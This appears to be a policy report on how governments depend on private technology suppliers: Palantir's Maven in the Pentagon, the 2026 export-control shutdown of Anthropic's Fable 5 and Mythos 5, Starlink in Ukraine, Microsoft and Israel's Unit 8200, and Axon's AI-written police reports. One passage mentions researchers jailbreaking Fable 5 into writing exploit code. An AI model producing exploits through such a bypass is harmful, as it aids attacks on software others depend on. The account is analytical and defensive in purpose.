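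Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, formally approved the command role in a memo on 9 March 2026. He ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, with its own long-term place in the defence budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that he also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, to the Pentagon's AI office. Future purchases would go through an Army agreement with Palantir. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes that agreement as merging all 75 of the Army's contracts with the company.

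The war with Iran then created demand for new functions, because Maven helped US forces strike targets so quickly that planners needed a better forecast of their munitions over the next 90 days. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, describes work to add supply chains, force readiness and budgeting to Maven, which he says has already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Another senior official says in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that the number of users doubled from about 50,000 in January as the Pentagon extended the platform to all commands and the National Guard Bureau.

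Some users are now required to use Maven. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) announced a licence that gives every Marine access, and DefenseScoop later reported that the Corps had made an app inside Maven compulsory for situation reports. While that requirement stands, Marines have to use the app for those reports even if a better product appears, whereas they could abandon an optional tool.

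Allies have also adopted Palantir's software. NATO bought its own version of Maven without competition in six months, one of its fastest purchases ever, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. In November 2026, Poland signed a contract with Palantir worth $300 million, according to Udinmwen's *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (2026). Shared software makes it easier for allies to fight together, but it also gives each country another reason to stay, because one that left would have to connect its new system to everyone else's.

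The main US steps were these:

| Date | What changed | Instrument | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Project starts with drone video | Deputy secretary's memo | — | Department of Defense |
| September 2020 | Palantir develops the platform | Competitive research contract | Up to $91.2 million | Army Contracting Command |
| May 2023 | Military buys five months of licences | Order without competition | $13 million | Poulson |
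| May 2024 | Five commands get access | Five-year contract | Up to $480 million | HigherGov |
| May 2025 | Army makes room for more licences | Change to the 2024 contract | Ceiling rises to nearly $1.3 billion | DefenseScoop |
| 2025 | Army merges its Palantir contracts | Ten-year agreement | Up to $10 billion for all Palantir products | Toh and Ayoub |
| March 2026 | Maven is to become a permanent programme | Deputy secretary's memo | — | DefenseScoop |
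| 2026 | Pentagon seeks wider access across the services | Budget request for 2027 | More than $1.5 billion | DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) |

A contract ceiling is the most that officials may order, not what they have spent. When the Army raised the ceiling in 2025, an official said the Army had not decided to buy anything.

Maven's expansion is a mild case of mission creep. Senior officials approved the large steps, and nobody hid the platform from them. But commanders found new uses for it, the Army raised the contract ceiling to meet demand, and Feinberg then made the wider role official. Congress passed no law about Maven at any of these steps. It could still refuse to fund the system, but by 2026 that would have meant taking it away from commanders who were using it in a war.

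### Speed, one picture and fewer staff

The military had good reason to want something like Maven, because its drones and satellites collected far more than analysts could look at. In a commercial comparison cited by CSIS, an executive at the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The information also sat in separate systems, some of which could not exchange data. Cukor recalled that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

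Maven's computer-vision models search live video and put a yellow box around a possible target. An analyst checks the label and moves the detection into a planning workflow. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, accounting for distance, time and fuel. An officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Stanley said people previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

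In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain.

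These figures are good evidence that Maven saves labour and time, but weaker evidence about the quality of decisions, because they measure targets and staff rather than mistakes. An exercise is also easier than a war, in which the enemy hides, jams signals and shoots back. The pace in Iran, a thousand targets in a day, is hard to interpret too. It averages one target every 86 seconds, but planners had probably selected many of them long before the war, so officers may have had much longer to consider each one.

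Maven's popularity also counts in its favour. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher who has worked at the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop that it is growing "because people like it". Still, the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much units rely on the platform. In August 2026 anonymous sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had disclosed little evidence of progress beyond "fragmented deployments".

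### Who checks the results

The inspector general's 2022 report is mostly favourable. The Maven team met its contractors every week and regularly inspected how well the algorithms performed. But it had not written its methods down, which raised the risk of lapses as the project grew and staff left. The team documented them before the report came out, and the inspector general closed the recommendation to do so. However, the evaluation was about contract management and did not cover Palantir's 2020 contract. An earlier evaluation of Maven, from 2019, is classified. The public cannot learn from either report how often Maven is wrong.

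Feinberg argued that programme status would bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and "clear lines of accountability". That is plausible, because a permanent programme has a named office and a budget that Congress can question. But Hegseth also halved the staff of the Pentagon office that independently tests weapons under realistic conditions, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), which cites research by Toh and Ayoub. Toh and Ayoub also doubt that the Pentagon can always get the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems.

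Checking Maven's output becomes more important as fewer people are involved in producing it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that by June 2026 Maven would send commands some intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with no one involved in producing or distributing it. An officer who receives such a report can still reject it, but is the first person who could notice an error.

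It could be hard to establish who is responsible for an error. *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield* (Kamien, 2026) describes a hypothetical database that still lists a building as a military facility after it has become an elementary school. Even if the detection software worked perfectly and the officer followed every step, the strike would hit a school. The fault could lie with the agency that failed to update the record, or with whoever designed a platform that did not show the record's age. Kamien suggests giving every such label an expiry date, after which someone must verify it again before a strike. The military can insist on this only if it controls how the platform defines a target.

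### Why the links matter more than the data

Maven has three layers, and the government's rights differ in each. Palantir owns the platform. Under the 2020 contract, the government has no rights to the code that Palantir wrote, even though public money paid for the work. The government keeps full ownership of the data it puts in. It may also use, for government purposes, any models, training data or code that it supplied and Palantir modified. If an agency gives Palantir a model for recognising tanks and Palantir improves it, the agency can use the improved version elsewhere.

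Maven also depends on the links between its data and its platform. Suppose one feed reports a vehicle at certain coordinates, another lists an enemy unit's equipment, and a third gives the fuel state of nearby aircraft. The Pentagon may own all three and be able to copy them to another supplier in an afternoon. But the new supplier's software would still need the definitions and relationships that identify the vehicle as part of the unit and specify how much fuel makes an aircraft "ready". Engineers call this set of definitions and relationships an ontology. Maven also needs a working connection to each source, and one command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.

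A buyer that owns the data but not the links therefore cannot use the data as the system does. The Army gave this reason for rejecting Palantir's competitors in 2023, when it found that their products lacked "dozens, if not hundreds" of data integrations and that developing a replacement would take several years. Officials wrote this to justify buying without competition, so they had an incentive to make the alternatives look bad. But the obstacle they described is real, and each data source or function added since then has probably made it larger.

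Kamien argues that contractors own these definitions as intellectual property and can change them without notice. US law requires major defence systems to have open interfaces, which let systems exchange data but do not ensure that they use the same definitions of "readiness" or "threat". A defence act for 2026 created a body to set common definitions, though Kamien says it does not yet cover the command platforms that most need it. He runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming tools to national security clients, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

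His claim about ownership is also less certain for Maven than for such platforms in general. The 2023 document gives Palantir the code and the government its "data and content", but does not mention an ontology. Whether a definition counts as code or content might depend on whether a Palantir engineer programmed it or an officer typed it in. In a notice on the merged contract, which BidNet Direct reproduces, the Army promises "consistent Army data rights and open system design". That could make it easier to switch to other software, especially if the Army can export the definitions in a form that the new software can read, but someone would still have to rebuild and test the connections.

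CSIS notes that coding agents now do most of the software development at many technology companies, so a rival might write a hundred integrations much faster than it could have in 2023. But writing code is only part of the delay. Stanley said it could take 18 months to get from a call for proposals to permission to run software on the Pentagon's networks, though his office is trying to shorten this.

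The larger obstacle to giving up Maven may be staffing and habits. If 20 officers do work that once took 2,000, the military cannot return to the old method without finding and training many more staff. The commands that use Maven most heavily probably depend on it to work at the speed officers now expect.

The Pentagon also has leverage. Toh and Ayoub put Palantir's defence revenue at $903 million in the 2025 financial year, and the contract ceilings do not oblige the Pentagon to place further orders. It could use that leverage to demand ownership of the definitions, or it could pay a second company to maintain copies of the most important connections. Stanley has chosen to license software rather than own it because, he said, the supplier then takes care of development. This is a reasonable way to get frequent improvements, but it leaves the knowledge of how to make them with Palantir.

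Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one AI provider and would never be again. Palantir says its software works with models from many companies, which should make it easier to replace an AI provider. But the Pentagon can use several providers' models inside Maven and still depend on Palantir to integrate them.

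## Who can switch a service off: Anthropic's models in June 2026, Starlink in Ukraine and Microsoft in Israel

Project Maven survived the departure of two suppliers because others could provide the same function. Users of some other services have had less time to adjust. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone, including parts of the US government. In 2022 Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to an area where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian navy. In 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli intelligence unit after journalists revealed what the unit stored on Microsoft's servers. A government can therefore lose a service because a state forbids it, an owner objects to a particular operation, or a supplier enforces its terms.

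### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that seemed to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The partners, who include operators of critical infrastructure, use such models to find weaknesses in software before attackers do.

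Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The directive did not cover American users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were cut off too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was using the public model at five o'clock and found it offline at eight. In Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026), he says the administration must have known that a total shutdown was the company's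 only option.

Anthropic could do this in an evening because, unlike the Pentagon's copies of Claude, both models were still within its reach.

Officials told Anthropic that they were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to other models, including much weaker ones, and every model it tested could do it. Anthropic was testing its own product, but its claim is specific and the government could check it.

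There may have been a second reason. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos 5. Anthropic then told the officials it had given access to about 50 more organisations, and took several days to name them. One was a South Korean telecoms company with suspected links to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, identifies it as SK Telecom and adds that the White House had the company's access revoked days before the order.

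Both reasons could be true, but neither explains very well why the order was so broad. A better filter would deal with a jailbreak and better vetting with a doubtful customer, and the customer in question had already lost access.

### Which governments and defenders lost access

Several organisations named in news reports about the shutdown had never used Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies cut off without notice. But shortly before the order, an ENISA source said access "has not yet been confirmed", according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. ENISA therefore lost access that it had been promised but had not yet received.

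The report about NATO is more plausible because Techzine also names the alliance as a member of Glasswing, but The Next Web does not describe any work NATO was doing with the model.

The South Korean government's Internet & Security Agency had joined the programme about ten days earlier, along with Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. Herald Business reported that they had received login credentials but were not yet actively using the model.

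The clearest case of a government losing a tool it already used was in the United States. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, were among those who lost access to Mythos 5. A US official told the Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos. These teams had been authorised to use Mythos only through Glasswing, and they lost it because of an order issued for national security.

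Others could fall back on Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had given to roughly 200 organisations. The NSA may have kept using it under a separate arrangement. Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, confirmed that they still had it. It was unclear how Anthropic decided who could keep the preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The government's order therefore left Anthropic with considerable discretion over which infrastructure defenders had a working model.

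In an open letter described in PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, security specialists argued that keeping the best tools from defenders is dangerous while attackers are improving fast. They also wrote that Mythos is good at finding flaws, but not uniquely so. This weakens the case for the order, since attackers could use other tools, but it also suggests that defenders could use them too.

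This was not dependence in the full sense, because nobody can have come to need a model within three days of its release, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* makes a similar point against those who called the order a "kill switch" for Europe, since customers lost two models and not the whole service. The same order would do far more damage a year after a model's release, if a power company had by then cut its security staff because the model was doing their work.

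### An approved list and a private letter

Access returned in stages, and on 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed more than 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. The government did not publish the list, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security newsletter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Infrastructure operators on it therefore could not safely make plans that depended on continued access.

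The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5. Britain had asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) confirmed ENISA's access only on 10 September, 90 days after the order.

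To get the export controls lifted, Anthropic changed its product and gave the government a standing role in its future releases. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. Lutnick tied lifting the controls to commitments on security risks and cooperation, according to a letter described by DW.

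The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to US firms selling chips to particular buyers in China. Just Security calls the letter to Anthropic unprecedentedly broad because it covered every foreigner in the world.

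Four members of Congress, two from each party, set out the legal problems in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They understood that he had relied on a rule about exports for "military intelligence end use", and asked what facts supported a finding of such use. They also asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the 2018 law requires before it controls an emerging technology, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when access could resume.

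An infrastructure operator would need answers to these questions to plan for another shutdown. The operator would also have trouble challenging a secret order addressed to someone else.

There is a reasonable case for letting a government act this quickly. If a model did give attackers a new weapon, a month of public consultation would leave them free to use it in the meantime. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It had also promoted the underlying model as too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition", a government will eventually believe you (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

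But speed is a reason to act first and explain soon afterwards. It does not justify withholding the explanation for good.

### Starlink over Crimea and Kherson

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, switched on Starlink in Ukraine at a Ukrainian minister's request in February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion. Soldiers soon used it to fly drones and direct artillery. No other satellite network offered as much capacity through such small and cheap terminals. SpaceX controlled where the terminals worked.

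Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea, which disconnected Ukrainian sea drones approaching the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage had never been on there, and Isaacson corrected his account. Both men now agree that Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage for the attack and that he refused. Musk said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He has also said US sanctions prevented him from offering service in Crimea without the government's approval.

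Events further north are still disputed. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian advance in late September 2022. At least a hundred terminals reportedly went offline, and troops trying to surround a Russian position lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which part was wrong. A few months before the report, Musk had said he would never turn off Ukraine's terminals.

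The Kherson report, if true, is much more serious than the refusal over Crimea, because an army can plan around a service that stops at a known line but not around one that stops in the middle of an advance. However, the Ukrainians seem not to have known where the line was in the Crimea case.

Even on the undisputed facts, a private citizen had a veto over a military operation. Musk's fear of escalation may have been reasonable, but the authority to weigh that risk belonged to Ukraine's elected government and its allies. Ukraine had little basis for demanding coverage in a particular place, partly because SpaceX had donated many of the terminals and other governments and private donors had paid for others.

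The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine. The contract gave the Pentagon, a large customer, a way to negotiate over coverage, but the Pentagon did not publish the terms.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's main agency for intercepting communications. Much of the archive was in the Netherlands.

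Microsoft had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products earlier that year and said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands.

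The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records. They had not looked at the unit's data, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. That promise is valuable to any government that stores secrets on a company's servers, but it means the supplier may learn of a serious breach only from journalists. Anthropic faced a similar limit at the Pentagon, where it could not see users' prompts.

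According to the Guardian, the unit moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, before Microsoft made its decision, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amazon did not confirm this, so the data's new location is less certain than the move. An Israeli official said that losing Microsoft's services had not damaged the military's capabilities. An official would probably say so even if it were untrue, but the speed of the move makes the claim believable.

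An existing contract may also have made Amazon a safer choice for the unit. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that Israel's 2021 cloud agreement with Google and Amazon forbids the companies to restrict the government's use of their services, even when that use breaks their standard terms. The clause has much the same purpose as the any-lawful-use clause that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic. It protects the customer from suddenly losing the service by removing the supplier's main way of responding to abuse.

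### Notice, fallback and remedy

| | Anthropic, 2026 | Starlink, 2022 | Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Commerce Department; Anthropic chose how to comply | Musk | Microsoft's executives |
| Notice to the user | None; offline within three hours | None reported | Seven weeks from the first press report |
| Fallback | Older Claude models, rival models and, for some, Mythos Preview | Radio and other links with less range or capacity | Another cloud company or the military's own servers |
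| User's main remedy | Lobbying in Washington | Asking Musk to change his mind | Moving the data |

A supplier that can switch off a service has leverage only if the user has no alternative. Microsoft could disable the unit's account, but the unit had already moved its archive elsewhere, so the company ended its own involvement but not the surveillance. Musk had far more leverage over Ukraine, because a boat already heading for Sevastopol could not switch to another communications system.

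Anthropic publicly objected to the US government's order in June 2026 but complied within hours. This is good evidence that governments have the upper hand over AI providers, at least those based in their own country. Allied governments had little influence, and the European Union had to take its case to the White House. According to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*, control over allies' access to such models gave President Trump unusual leverage at the July summit.

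Using this power also had drawbacks for the US government. A week before the order, the president had told agencies in a memorandum to end contracts with uncooperative AI companies, but according to Breaking Defense, the memorandum allowed waivers where national security required the product. The government evidently expected to need some of the companies it was punishing. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, thought the order would also alarm companies on good terms with the administration, because it showed how suddenly the government could damage their business.

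No court or regulator could restore the service in time to help any of the users. They had to persuade whoever had made the decision, which is easier for a prime minister than for a water company.

Using two American AI providers gives a foreign government good protection against a decision by either company, but much less against a decision by the US government. ENISA received a cybersecurity model from OpenAI before it got Mythos 5, as Newman reports. But OpenAI is also American, and in June it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after a request from the US government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

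### The request to pause cryptography research

By December 2026 the US government was influencing what AI providers could research as well as whom they could serve. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and reported them to the government. The NSA then asked the companies to pause this research, according to several news reports based on anonymous sources.

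In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

A day later, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. In the version published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), one of two sources says that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both say that Google's nearly stopped in November. But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says it is unclear whether every company complied.

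The joint statement does not contradict these reports, because a company can stop looking for new attacks and still test what its models can do. But the statement does not mention that the government had asked for anything to stop.

If the reports are right, the companies did what the NSA wanted without a published order. They had reasons to agree other than fear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast that the government has correctly decided to make the decisions about such research. But the companies had also seen in June how quickly a formal order could shut down a product. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. A company that knows this may treat a request much like an order.

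The NSA has leverage over what the companies may do next, but it also relies on them to report the weaknesses their models find, because it cannot respond to a weakness it does not know about. Geo News reports that the agency is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive work.

A pause also affects banks, hospitals and other governments that never agreed to it. They use the same cryptography and benefit when a friendly researcher finds a flaw early enough for them to replace it. They can't easily challenge an informal request, since there is no published decision to appeal. One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to do the research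 that Americans cannot. If he is right, the pause will cause American defenders to learn about some weaknesses later than their opponents do.

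## Policing: AI-written police reports and Palantir's data platforms

Police may arrest or charge someone partly because of what a program produced, and afterwards nobody may be able to work out how much it mattered. In policing, this accountability gap is a more pressing problem than a sudden loss of AI software, which a force could usually manage because officers can still write reports and look up addresses themselves. The gap can arise with Draft One, a product from the US police equipment company Axon that writes reports from body-camera recordings, and with Palantir's platforms, which combine personal records from many sources for US immigration officers and for police in some German states.

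### From the body camera to the courtroom

Axon launched Draft One in spring 2024 and built it on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 (Adams, Barter and colleagues, *No Man's Hand*, 2024). A department that buys Draft One therefore relies on OpenAI, although its contract is with Axon.

Suppose an officer stops a car and arrests the driver after an argument. Axon's software turns the camera's audio into a transcript. The officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest. The software sends the transcript and these details to the OpenAI model with Axon's instructions, and the model returns a narrative with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes the report into the department's records system. A supervisor approves the report, and a prosecutor reads it when deciding whether to charge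 the driver.

Errors can enter at almost any point. In Heber City, Utah, a draft report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the microphone had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background (retold in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier*, 2026). The transcription program can also mishear or invent words, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) points out that the language model may then add more mistakes. Subtler errors are more dangerous because a tired officer would miss them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that investigated Draft One in 2025, asks what happens if a suspect says "yeah" only to show that they are listening, and the model treats it as agreement or a confession.

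Draft One uses the audio and ignores the video. If a driver raises both hands and nobody mentions it, the draft will leave it out. The draft may also report as fact an officer's shout that the driver is reaching for something. When police in Manchester, New Hampshire, tested the tool, they trained officers to describe aloud what they were doing and seeing, because this improved the drafts. That is a sensible way to use an audio tool, but it can turn an officer's first impression in a tense moment into the written account. The officer then reads that account before writing down their own memory of events, which may change what they remember.

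Axon's software can help guard against careless review by inserting deliberate errors for the officer to find or requiring the officer to write a minimum share of the text. But departments have been switching such safeguards off, according to Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025). EFF also found that a bug had let officers bypass them at least three times.

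### Does it save time?

Police have good reason to want help with paperwork. Manchester had 249 full-time officers when it was authorised to have 271, and many other US departments are also short of staff. Axon's claims for Draft One are large. Axon (2025) put the total saving at 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each, based on surveys of users. It also quoted the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, as saving 67 per cent of their time, though an earlier Axon testimonial from the same department put the figure at 82 per cent. The lead researcher on the Manchester trial, a former police officer, distrusted the higher figure because it came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*

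The Manchester trial gives much better evidence. Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They timed 755 reports from opening to submission and found no significant difference between the groups. The confidence intervals below, calculated from the study's standard errors, show the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data.

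| Reports counted | Average without Draft One | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 111 minutes | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 minutes | 3 minutes slower | 4 faster to 10 slower |
| Under four hours | 51 minutes | 2 minutes slower | 6 faster to 10 slower |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | Less than 1 minute slower | 3 faster to 4 slower |

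The result for all reports is close to useless because it is consistent with both a very large saving and a substantial loss. The researchers had planned for report times with a standard deviation of 47 minutes, but the variation in the trial was about eleven times larger, presumably because some officers opened a report and finished it much later. Their main test was therefore weaker than they say. A further analysis on a logarithmic scale, which gives very long reports less weight, is more informative and puts the effect between 20 per cent faster and 20 per cent slower. Manchester's officers could have saved a little time, but far less than 67 per cent.

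This is probably because the narrative is only part of the report. Officers also fill in separate entries for every witness, suspect and piece of property, and many already use templates for common offences. A better language model than GPT-4 might write a better narrative without saving time on those entries. Axon has since built another tool, Form One, to fill in such fields. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested it for seven months, and one officer complained that corrections had turned a 30-second form into a three-minute one. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

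KQED quotes the lead researcher cautioning that the Manchester study covered one department at one time. But the other independent evidence is no more encouraging. At Hertfordshire Constabulary in England, a different tool, used to write witness statements, added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to an ACLU summary. The evaluation, described in the Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, also found invented details, and statements that were harder to read.

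Draft One could be useful even without saving time if it improved reports. Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) reports a blind comparison in which Draft One's narratives had better terminology and coherence than officers' own, and similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity. It did not list accuracy among the five qualities. In a later experiment, Adams et al. gave 92 experienced police supervisors a set of 80 reports from the trial, 20 of them written with Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, enough to move an average report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile.

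This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.038, but the experiment tested six qualities. If the ratings are independent, there is about a one in five chance of getting at least one result that extreme by luck. The experiment's other findings matter more for oversight. The supervisors could not tell which reports involved AI. They noticed that those reports were less complete, but approved them just as often as the others. A supervisor who reads only the report has no way to know about events that appear in the video but not in the audio.

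### The missing first draft

Axon designed Draft One so that its original text disappears when the officer closes the window. EFF found a recording in which an Axon product manager explained that the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reports that Axon defended the design by saying that police have long kept only the final report. That is a fair description of past practice, but when an officer types a report alone, every sentence in it is the officer's. With Draft One, a defence lawyer who wants to know whether the officer or the model wrote that the driver "made a threatening gesture" has to rely on the officer's memory. An officer caught in a false statement can blame the software, and an honest officer has no way to prove that the software was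 at fault.

Without the draft, no one can measure how carefully officers review the text. If a police chief could compare drafts with final reports, the chief could soon learn whether officers correct the drafts or simply sign. Instead, the chief has only logs of when an officer requested a draft and when the officer signed the acknowledgement.

Some departments cannot list the reports written with Draft One. Lafayette told EFF that it had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because its officers add a sentence to each report disclosing the use of AI. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a journalist's request for such reports, Axon told them that it tracked the reports internally, and it exported the data. Axon could therefore identify reports that the department could not find itself.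 At the Pentagon, by contrast, Anthropic could not see how its customer used the model.

In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the legal scholar Ferguson considers how AI-assisted reports affect courts. According to Adams and colleagues, his concerns include how a lawyer can cross-examine a witness about text that a model composed, and whether the defence should receive the model's instructions and logs. He is particularly worried about minor offences, where a plea bargain may rest largely on the report and nobody may ever watch the recording.

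### Prosecutors and the California law

Prosecutors have considerable power to stop police using a tool like this, because police have little use for a report that prosecutors won't accept. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narrative produced with AI's help. In the office's memo, which EFF quotes, the prosecutors say they do not fear new technology and hope such reports will become reliable. But if experienced supervisors cannot recognise an AI-assisted report, a prosecutor probably cannot either, so the ban depends on officers admitting that they used AI.

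Since 1 January 2026, California Penal Code section 13663 has required any police report written fully or partly with AI to name every program used and state prominently that AI helped to write it. The officer must sign the report to confirm that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. Suppliers may not sell the data or use it for their own purposes, but they may access it to improve accuracy or refine the system, an exception that could be broad.

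Before the law passed, EFF argued that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply with it. But the law requires the police department to keep the draft, so a department could comply by saving its own copy before anyone edits the text. In *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department told staff about the new requirements, reminded them that they were responsible for everything in their reports, and said detailed rules would follow.

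A defendant in California is now in a much better position than one in a state where the draft isn't kept, but the law leaves some gaps. If an officer generates three drafts and uses the third, the department has to keep only the first. It doesn't have to keep a record of Axon's instructions to the model. Under the law, a draft is also not the officer's statement, which is fair to an officer who corrected a mistake but makes the draft less useful for challenging the officer's account. The law sets no penalty for breaking the rules. It also gives the defendant no right to see the draft, so access depends on the ordinary rules about disclosing evidence.

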